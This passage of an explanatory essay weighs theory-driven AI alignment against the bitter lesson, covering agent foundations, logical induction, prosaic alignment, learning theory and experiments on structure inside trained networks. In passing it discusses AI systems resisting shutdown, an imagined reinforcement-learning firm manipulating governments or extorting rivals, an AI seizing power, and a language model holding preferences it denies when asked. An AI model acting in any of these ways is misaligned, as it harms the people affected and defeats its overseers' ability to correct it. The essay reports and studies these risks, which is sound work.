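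SimpleFold's score on the harder test also rose with size, from 0.611 with 100 million parameters to 0.720 with three billion. But going from 1.6 billion to three billion added only 0.008, even though the largest model also had over four times as much training data. At that rate, scaling alone would take a long time to match AlphaFold 2.

SimpleFold depends heavily on the specialised models it is meant to replace. Biologists had determined only about 160,000 of its training structures by experiment. The largest version also learned from nearly nine million structures predicted by earlier folding models, including AlphaFold 2. Wang and colleagues removed the specialised geometry from the network, but some of its contribution came back through the training data. Their result shows that a plain network can learn to predict how proteins fold once such data exists. Nobody has yet shown that a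 plain network could have made the original breakthrough from the experimental structures alone.

### Parsimony as a goal

Scientists want more than accurate prediction. Cranmer argues in an essay that seeking parsimony, or the simplest account that fits the evidence, is part of discovery. By that standard, physicists who had a billion-parameter network that predicted the planets' orbits perfectly would still look for something like Newton's law of gravitation.

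Kreiman and colleagues tested how close scaling can get to such a law. They invented three worlds in which the energy between two atoms falls as 1/*r*, 1/*r*² or 1/*r*⁴, where *r* is the distance between them, and trained transformers on the total energies without revealing the formula. They then measured how each network's attention between pairs of atoms fell with distance. In small networks trained on little data, the exponents were in the right order but well off. They moved closer to the true values with more data and larger networks. The networks had picked up much of the law without built-in physics, but the researchers had the idea of looking for a power of distance and fitted one to the networks' internal numbers.

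## From the record to theory-driven alignment: the argument step by step

Kreiman and colleagues knew to look for a power of distance inside their networks because physicists have written laws of that form for centuries. Some alignment researchers hope to find equally compact laws for agents, and many of them started before there were any capable artificial agents to study. Their approach, theory-driven alignment, begins with a mathematical or conceptual account of agents rather than experiments on current models. Sutton's record gives a reason to doubt this approach, but the argument from chess programs to alignment takes several steps.

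### What agent foundations studied

The best-known programme of this kind is agent foundations, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent accept correction when its designers get something wrong. They focused mainly on reliability because it offered the most problems that researchers could start on immediately.

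The starting point was expected utility, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. An agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number, its utility U(*o*), and takes the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 scores 9, so it beats one with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 16, which scores 8 (in both cases, failure is worth nothing). The usual defence of the formula is that agents who violate it lose by their own standards. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer.

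The formula is easy to apply when the agent stands outside the problem, like a gambler choosing a bet. Soares and Fallenstein were interested in agents that are part of the world they reason about, and the formula doesn't fully specify how those agents should choose. Suppose a program plays a one-off game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the program treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting always scores higher. But identical programs make identical moves, so either both get 3 or both get 1, and cooperating is better. Researchers had no general rule for which other facts change along with an agent's choice, for example when the opponent is a slightly different program that makes the same move 98% of the time.

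It is also hard to specify a goal that still applies when an agent's understanding of the world changes. Someone might ask an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent later adopts a deeper theory of physics with no atoms in it, there must be some way to identify which parts of the new theory count as diamond. Correcting an agent is difficult too. Researchers tried to find preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein knew of only a partial solution.

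They compared their aim with Claude Shannon's 1950 account of ideal chess as a search through the full tree of continuations. That search is impractical, but it defines what a good move is, and they thought it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without that definition. Later programs support the comparison, since Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero evaluate positions differently but all search a tree.

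### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so anyone who knows a formula for π should be certain of its 10^100th digit. Real reasoners don't have time to work out every consequence, and agent foundations researchers needed an account of how they should assign probabilities to statements they cannot yet prove or disprove.

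MIRI's researchers produced one in *Logical Induction* (2016). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain it as a stock market:

1. Every logical statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so a price of 50 cents means 50%.
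2. Each day, a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements.
3. Traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).
4. The reasoner sets prices so that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

To set the prices, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets. It then looks for prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing, whichever unsettled statements turn out to be true.

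About a tenth of the statements "digit number 10^*n* of π is a 7", for larger and larger *n*, will be true if nobody can find a pattern in these digits. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share of each, collect 20 cents every time and pay out $1 a tenth of the time. The trader would make an average of 10 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must approach 10 cents. Similar arguments show that the reasoner learns patterns among statements long before it can prove the statements, and that its beliefs about its own beliefs become accurate.

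*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. The algorithm solved a problem that Soares and Fallenstein had listed as open two years earlier. It is far too slow to use, and its guarantee applies only in the long run, so a trader may exploit bad prices for a very long time before they improve. It runs through many strategies and learns from which ones make money, without any hand-built knowledge about π or anything else, so it is more like AIXI than Cyc.

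### What became of the programme

By 2016 MIRI was planning a parallel agenda on advanced machine learning. According to a note later added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the name "Agent Foundations" was meant to distinguish the two agendas. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, compared with $30 million for OpenAI and almost $10 million for university groups. Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's technical safety work, noted that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers.

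Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI has supported, told Will Petillo in an interview that the institute had since turned to outreach and policy because it believed there was too little time left to develop the theory. The problems of the identical programs, the diamonds and the shutdown button still have no generally accepted solutions. A few researchers continue the work, mostly alone or in small groups, and disagree about its purpose. One early contributor, who supplied the main idea for a result on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, now considers the field extremely enjoyable mathematics with little connection to the AI that companies are building.

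### Three uses of theory

A theory of agents could help with alignment in at least three ways:

- As a blueprint. Designers build an agent with a goal, a world model and a planner as separate parts, and prove that the whole behaves as intended.
- As a description. Whatever is inside a capable agent, it behaves roughly as the theory says. If every such agent comes close to maximising some utility, then theorems about maximisers apply to it, including the conclusion that most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off.
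- As an analysis of learning. Researchers start from a training procedure and its data and work out what kind of system will result.

MIRI's agenda combined the blueprint with the description. Soares and Fallenstein wanted their idealised agents to serve as a standard for judging practical designs, as Shannon's tree does for chess programs. They did not expect anyone to run the agents directly.

### The argument

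The case against theory-driven alignment has four premises:

1. Designs that people choose because the structure seems natural to them eventually lose to general methods on capability.
2. Developers will use the most capable methods.
3. The resulting systems will lack the structure that theories of agents assume.
4. A theory about structure that a system lacks does not help people align it.

If all four hold, theory-driven alignment deserves less money and attention than it would have if structured designs had won.

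The record supports the first premise best where people wrote the contents of a system, such as Deep Blue's chess features or a translation program's grammar rules. The support is weaker where people chose only how to divide the system into parts. AlphaZero has a policy and a value estimate, and Sutton himself wants an agent with four named components. So a design with a labelled place for a goal could still compete, but one in which people write out the whole goal in terms they understand looks much more like the systems that lost.

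How far the second premise holds depends on the size of the gap. Developers might accept a design that was slightly less capable if it were clearly safer. But few companies would choose one that needed ten times the compute unless governments required every company to do so.

The third premise does not follow from the first two. They concern what people build in, but training could produce similar structure without anyone asking for it, and whether it does is a question for experiments on trained systems. The fourth premise is nearly a truism for a blueprint, since a safety proof about a machine is no protection if nobody builds the machine. It is much less obvious for the other uses.

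| Use of theory | What it assumes about the system | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | People designed its parts and know what they contain | Severe: the first two premises are almost enough |
| Description | Its behaviour fits the theory, whatever its parts | Depends on the third premise |
| Analysis of learning | A known procedure trained it | Slight |

The argument also depends on all four premises being true. Someone might give them probabilities of 90%, 90%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 34%. These numbers are invented, but a person with similar estimates could think each premise more likely than not and still have reason to support some theoretical work.

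### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on the logic of probability, made the most careful early case for putting other research first. In November 2016, more than two years before "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that powerful AI might come from scaling known methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. He called such AI "prosaic", which gave prosaic alignment its name. One of his reasons, which Sutton would later give too, was that over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and compute had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He put the chance of prosaic general AI above 10%, which now looks cautious.

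Christiano argued that researchers could start on prosaic alignment immediately, because not knowing the details of future systems slows them down by only a limited amount. If the most likely version of some detail has probability *p*, they can work on the assumption that it is correct, so knowing the answer in advance would speed them up by at most a factor of 1/*p*. With four equally likely designs, for example, they would work at most four times as fast if they knew the right one. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research is about ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, and prosaic AI is most likely if AI arrives early.

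Christiano thought the problem was difficult. Reinforcement learning can optimise any reward that a program can easily calculate, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system carry out people's wishes. He imagined a company run by a reinforcement learning system with profit as its reward. The system might make cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate governments or extort money from competitors. Agreements to limit these systems would be fragile, since any company could gain by cheating. His account supports the second premise.

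Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align prosaic AI. Christiano replied that this claim is hard to establish because it covers every solution anyone might think of. He added that if it were true, people would need to know, because they would have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

He argues against studying a kind of AI that may never exist. His argument still allows plenty of theoretical work on the kind that does exist, and the research he was proposing was itself largely theoretical. But his argument undermines the hope that developers would wait for a better-understood design.

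### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, then a sceptic about agent foundations, traced his doubts to an assumption behind the field that he called "realism about rationality". Physicists can define momentum exactly, as mass times velocity, and prove things about it. Biologists also rely on evolutionary fitness, but nobody can write a short equation for it in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on the entire organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to resemble momentum, but Ngo thought it was more like fitness, partly because human minds and neural networks both look messy.

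This is close to Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and it counts mainly against theory as a description. Ngo later described the disagreement more precisely, as being about how much we can learn from the ideal case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems people worry about. A theorem about a perfect reasoner may be true and still be of little help in understanding a system that is merely better than people at most things.

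Fitness has no simple formula, but natural selection is a simple theory of the process that shapes organisms. Darwin could explain why eyes evolve without fully describing any particular eye. If intelligence is like fitness, we may be able to form a theory of how training produces minds even if we can't form one of the finished minds.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated alignment in 2021, Ngo asked what utility theory predicts that people did not already know. Yudkowsky thought it was a deep theory with real consequences, comparable to thermodynamics, which lets a physicist reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without finding the specific flaw. Ngo wanted to see predictions made in advance. The demand is fair, because if the utility function can be anything, even a machine that twitches forever maximises a function that rewards twitching, and the theory rules out no behaviour.

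The researcher John Wentworth responded to the debate with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, and a full cycle wastes energy. If utility theory describes the cell, it should be possible to give every substance a value such that the cell shuts down any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. A biologist could test this without knowing the values in advance, by checking whether any consistent set fits the measurements. Wentworth had not seen such a test, so he made the prediction without knowing how it would turn out. But the relevant resources are obvious in a bacterium, whereas for an AI system, most of the difficulty is deciding what it is supposed to be maximising.

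In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) sees little use for experiments in this field. He thinks that powerful agents do not exist yet and that current models do not display the behaviour he wants to understand. He compares his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed without building any hardware. He argues that researchers already know the laws that govern an AI system but do not understand what follows from them.

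A long reply to Altair's essay objects that this comparison depends on a selection effect, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. We can also study humans and language models, which both act like agents in some respects but not in others. If a theory applies to neither, there is little reason to be confident that it will apply to the first dangerous AI. Another commenter pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments contributed to relativity and information theory, although physicists went on to test relativity.

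Defenders of utility theory have a reasonable reply to evidence from current models. According to one comment on *another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, their claim is about generally intelligent systems that reshape the world, so today's models don't test it. But this reply would protect the theory from any evidence collected while there is still time to act.

Ngo has since changed his mind. He now does research on agent foundations and endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised. He also thinks agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific ideas, and that most of the field has settled for improving existing systems step by step.

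### Capability without understanding

Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's agenda with Fallenstein, accepts the bitter lesson but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the critics of theory. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he agrees that the fastest way to more powerful AI will probably keep revealing little about how it works. But he thinks people are unlikely to align AI smarter than themselves without a science of artificial minds. On this view, the record is evidence that the world is on a dangerous path, not that theory has become unnecessary.

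In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had already allowed that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, but they doubted that anyone could then align them. The success of deep learning therefore does not refute their position, since it is one of the outcomes they wanted to prepare for. They had hoped, though, that the theory would come first.

Soares (2023) describes three obstacles. First, understanding an AI system well enough to direct it would also show developers how to make it more capable, probably before they could direct it. Second, without a mature science, regulators could not tell real solutions from false ones when one company pointed to its model's politeness and another to its test scores. Third, the decisive test of any theory would come the first time an AI could seize power. He compares testing it earlier to making a man mock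 dictator of a town to find out how he would behave with a real army. He adds that Newton's mechanics had passed countless tests but would still fail an engineer who sent a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

The first obstacle is hard to reconcile with the bitter lesson. If understanding how a network works would make it more capable, then developers neglect that understanding only because scaling is quicker. That would weaken the first premise, because a design that people understood could be the more capable one. It would also make theory dangerous to publish. Soares recommends stopping the development of more capable AI and finding another route to a good future, which goes well beyond increasing funding for theorists.

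One reader objected with the example of the Wright brothers, who did not work out how to steer an aeroplane before working out how to fly one. They built gliders, discovered that much of the published data on wings was wrong, and collected their own. On this reader's account, they solved control quickly once they had a workable glider. This is decent evidence that understanding can grow out of capability. But the brothers could crash a glider and try again, whereas Soares's third obstacle concerns a situation in which nobody can try again after a failure.

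### Theories of learning

Kosoy's research shows that a theorist can accept Sutton's view of AI almost completely. She told Petillo that recent technology strongly supports the hypothesis that learning captures most of what people mean by thinking, and she bases her whole programme on that hypothesis. The programme starts from AIXI and the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and tries to add what they lack as an account of real-world agents. It does not involve writing facts about the world into a system, so the record of hand-built knowledge hardly counts against it.

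A simple theorem shows how this kind of theory can apply to a system without describing its insides. Suppose a learner chooses from a list of *H* possible rules, one of them correct, and settles on any rule that fits all its training examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its error on new examples will be no more than *ε* if the number of training examples is at least

(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

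For a million rules, an error of at most 1%, and 99% confidence, this comes to (13.8 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 1,840 examples. The theorem holds whether or not anyone can read the rule the learner picked.

The theorem also shows where such theory falls short. A network with AlexNet's 60 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, can represent up to 2^1,920,000,000 different rules. Under the formula, guaranteeing an error below 15% would require nearly nine billion pictures, but AlexNet learned from 1.2 million. Deep networks evidently do much better than the theorem guarantees, and Kosoy acknowledges that nobody has a full mathematical account of why. She hopes to add one to her theory when others find it. The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Alignment is hardest when they don't, because people would rely on an AI in situations very unlike its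 training.

Kosoy gives several reasons for not working on deep learning directly. Other algorithms may produce the AI that matters. She thinks that asking what it means for any system to be aligned requires a general theory. She also wants the theory to cover people, so that it can specify how an AI should learn their values.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) start from the networks people actually train. They argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics" because it resembles the branches of physics that describe motion. They point out that nothing about the process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step. The obstacle is that the parts interact in complicated ways.

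They offer five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple laws for overall performance, progress in understanding training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks. One of the exact results, which needs only a little algebra, concerns a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. If *g* is the slope of the error with respect to the product *ab*, training in very small steps changes *a* at the rate −*gb* and *b* at the rate −*ga*. Then *a*² − *b*² changes at the rate −2*gab* + 2*gab*, which is zero, so it stays constant throughout training.

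This is enough to predict the final weights. Suppose the data require a product of 6. A network that starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 will end near 2.77 and 2.16. One that starts with both weights at 1.41 computes almost exactly the same function at first, but ends with both at 2.45. Both networks end up computing the same function, so the difference is harmless here. In a large network, it matters which solution training finds, because many solutions can fit the training data and still behave differently on new data.

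Theory has also become useful in practice. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is expensive to tune on a large model. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote it as

*η* = *η*₀ × width^*c*

and worked out how such exponents must be set for a very wide network to keep learning new features. Developers can then find *η*₀ on a small model and use it for a large one. If *c* is −1, for example, and a rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 8,192 should be about 0.0003. Simon told Imbue, the AI company that supports his research, that large developers used this method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Yang's theory strictly covers only the limit of infinite width, and researchers are still working out why it does so well at ordinary sizes.

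None of this conflicts with the bitter lesson, because the theory makes scaling cheaper and assumes nothing about whether a trained network contains a goal or a planner. Simon and colleagues also argue that the theory matters for safety, because people will find it hard to regulate a technology they cannot describe. They hope learning mechanics will support interpretability research, as evolution supports anatomy, by showing when that field's assumptions hold. One such assumption is that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal numbers.

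They acknowledge that much work remains. They separate the study of networks into levels that resemble physics, biology and psychology, and place a model's goals and personality at the psychology level. Learning mechanics is at the physics level, which is furthest from goals. Alignment researchers therefore face an awkward choice between the theory that fits current systems best but explains the least about their goals, and agent foundations, which is about goals but may not fit current systems.

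### From capability to alignment

Much of the fourth premise's appeal comes from inferring that, because nobody needed a theory of chess positions to build the best chess programs, perhaps nobody needs a theory of agents to align AI. But search and learning succeeded in chess because every game produces a result. Speech systems had transcripts to match, and AlphaProof had Lean to accept or reject each proof. Developers can score how an AI behaves in tests, but they cannot directly score how it would behave once it was too powerful for anyone to correct, and more compute does not solve that problem. Kosoy makes the related point that enough optimisation, even by a process as crude as evolution, tends to produce capable agents, while nothing comparable pushes them towards human values.

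Theory could help define what the score should be, as Shannon's tree did for chess, but it would not show that a given system meets that standard. Go players have beaten superhuman learned programs by exploiting their blind spots, even though the rules of Go are completely known and Shannon's account of ideal play covers Go as well as chess. Soares and Fallenstein recognised this in 2014. They wanted to know both what problem a system should solve and why a particular system would solve it, and they expected an answer to the second question only once practical systems existed.

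People sometimes establish safety without theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Drug trials are informative because the patients in them resemble later patients, and because a bad drug harms a limited number of people before someone withdraws it. If tests on today's AI are similarly informative about future AI, developers may be able to align AI by experiment, with theory as an aid. But if a much more capable system would behave differently because it had new options, as Soares expects, developers need a theory to connect experiments on weaker systems to stronger ones. The record in chess, speech and vision does not show which case holds, because failures in those fields were lost games or misheard words, and researchers could try again.

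Even if alignment needs a theory, researchers may not find one in time, and MIRI's leaders came to doubt that they would. Kosoy is more patient, partly because she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, a forecast that fewer researchers would now share. AI systems like those behind the mathematical results of 2026 could shorten the work considerably, but those results came from questions that people had already stated exactly. Agent foundations has few such questions. Altair says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and there is no agreed definition of an agent that accepts correction. Soares and Fallenstein warned that it would be risky to delegate a crucial task to an AI before understanding exactly what the task was.

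## Structure in systems that were not designed to have it

The case against theory-driven alignment assumes that systems trained by general methods will lack the structure that theories of agents describe. Designers have mostly stopped writing goals and planners into their systems, but training might produce them anyway. "Structure" can mean at least three things here:

- A concept is readable: someone who examines the network's internal numbers can work out, for example, whether a chess king is in danger.
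- The network uses the concept: changing those numbers changes the output in the way the concept predicts.
- The whole system is organised as an agent: something in it works as a goal, and something else works as a planner that chooses actions to reach the goal.

A concept that researchers can read from a network's internal state may play no part in what the network does. An analyst can guess the weather from a shop's receipts, because umbrella sales rise when it rains, but the till doesn't use the weather to add up prices. A network can also use thousands of concepts without pursuing a goal, as a translation program does. Theories of agents depend on the claim that networks pursue goals, but most of the evidence is about which concepts researchers can read from them.

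### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good place to look for human concepts, because it learned chess without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with concepts that people had already written as code. These included the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 others, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept they trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept from the network's internal numbers:

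predicted value = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers, the *z*s. The probe learned its weights *w* from up to 100,000 positions in human games, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one could learn chess concepts by itself and reveal nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues then tested the probe on new positions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

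The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 at the tenth layer once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and became more accurate from layer to layer. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find.

In 12 of the positions with the probe's largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such captures because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

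These findings concern concepts that can be read from the network. McGrath and colleagues warn that they measured correlation, and that a probe may detect something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. Testing whether the network uses a concept is harder, because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king, an experimenter cannot move the queen out of danger without putting the king in check.

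Probes also detect only what people think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network, checked that another AI system could learn them, and worked with four of the world's top grandmasters to see whether people could too. People may therefore be able to learn structure in a network that nobody had named before.

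### A theorem about world models

A different approach is to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must have a certain kind of structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did this for world models, meaning predictions of what each action will lead to. They make these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
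- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent accepts any goal made of up to *n* sub-goals. Its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible, where *δ* is its failure rate.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability *p*. An experimenter asks the agent to pull it 100 times and to commit in advance to the door opening either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If it switches from one to the other when *k* is around 30, then *p* must be about 0.3. By repeating this for every action and state, the experimenter can reconstruct the world's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

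The error in each reconstructed probability is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *p* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound is about 0.07 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals and about 0.007 for goals with up to 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

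*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, and weakens the requirement of generality. The result still does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the world's probabilities.

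This helps one part of agent theory, because the result holds whether or not anyone designed the world model. But the theorem shows only that an outsider could extract a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also does not explain where goals come from, because the experimenter supplies them, so an agent that met every assumption could have an excellent world model and no goal of its own.

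### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

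If a model's preferences are coherent, a single list of utilities should explain them. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, and fitted these numbers to the answers using

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 0.7, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

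The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. As capability increased, the utility models assigned to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations.

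This partly answers Ngo's complaint that utility theory rules nothing out. The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had not used for fitting, so the test could have failed, and the results were noticeably worse for small models.

But a system can rank things consistently without having a goal. A program that ranked sentences by how cheerful they sound would never produce a cycle, yet it would not be trying to make anything happen. Requiring an "A" or "B" also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference, and averaging over the two orders can make a habit of picking the first option look like indifference. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but the choices were still hypothetical, and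 the models were not given long tasks in which they could pursue an outcome.

Some of the fitted values are also hard to interpret. The utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. This could be a hidden value that affects the model's decisions, or a side effect of how the researchers combined thousands of small comparisons. Testing whether a model acts on the supposed preference when doing so hurts its performance on an assigned task would help distinguish the two.

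### How networks can agree and still differ

Two networks can match on all their training data and compute different things. Suppose the training data are the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Both of these rules fit perfectly:

- *y* = 2*x*
- *y* = 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

For *x* = 4 they give 8 and 14, but they are equally accurate on the training data and on any new data that contains only the same three inputs.

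Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this kind of difference in a network that predicts orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

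*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A transformer that had learned Newton's mechanics should have found this easy. To see what it had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula matching the predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them left out the distance altogether. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

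The transformer did not need Newton's law for its original task. Planets in this simulation move in ellipses, so a network can continue an orbit by fitting a curve to the earlier positions, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. The test is also harsher than it looks, because the training data contained very little information about one of the two masses in the formula. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. This might excuse errors about mass, but it doesn't explain why the distance disappeared.

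Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal about 90% of the time or more. When they then trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Its original training had rewarded it only for predicting the next move, so it had kept enough information about the board to do that.

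These results are hard to compare with those for AlphaZero. Vafa and colleagues argue that a probe can recover many different descriptions of the same situation from a network, but cannot show which one the network relies on. Their own test examines how a network extends a small amount of new information, which is closer to measuring what the network relies on. But the test involves further training, which changes the network, so it does not directly show what the original orbit predictor was computing.

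Whether a network learns a physical law can depend on the structure built into it. Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier team recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) re-examined the unexplained failure and concluded that a transformer's inductive biases guide which world model it learns. Kreiman and colleagues' networks, which came close to the correct power of distance, were trained on energies rather than positions. General training can therefore lead a network to something like a physical law, but good predictions do not guarantee that it has learned one.

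### The two skulls

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still differ inside. Suppose the brightness of a picture depends on *x*, the distance to the right of its centre line. One network computes 3 × |*x*|, ignoring the sign of *x*. Another computes 3 × max(*x*, 0) + 3 × max(−*x*, 0), which handles the right and left sides separately. Both draw the same symmetrical picture. Changing a 3 to a 4 brightens both sides of the first network's picture but only one side of the second's.

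*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred small networks that each draw a single picture. They chose the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures at a time, usually with no target in mind. One of the resulting networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same architecture but random weights, and trained it conventionally to copy the skull until the two pictures looked identical.

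Because the only inputs are positions in the picture, the researchers could also display what each unit computes as an image. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The conventionally trained network is a patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers also looked for hidden symmetry in combinations of units, but did not find a tidier arrangement.

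Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, in which the network represents one fact several times and mixes facts that ought to be independent. They suspect that large models have the same problem. Their example is GPT-3, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals.

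The evidence about large models is weak. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Kumar and colleagues accept that newer models show fewer such failures, though they argue that the internal problem could remain. Training a network to draw one skull also puts little pressure on it to represent symmetry as a general rule, whereas a language model is trained on the same arithmetic in millions of settings. But if a model's goals were fractured in this way, it might be honest about medicine for one reason and about money for another, and developers who corrected one would have no assurance about the other.

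### Are large networks too complex to explain?

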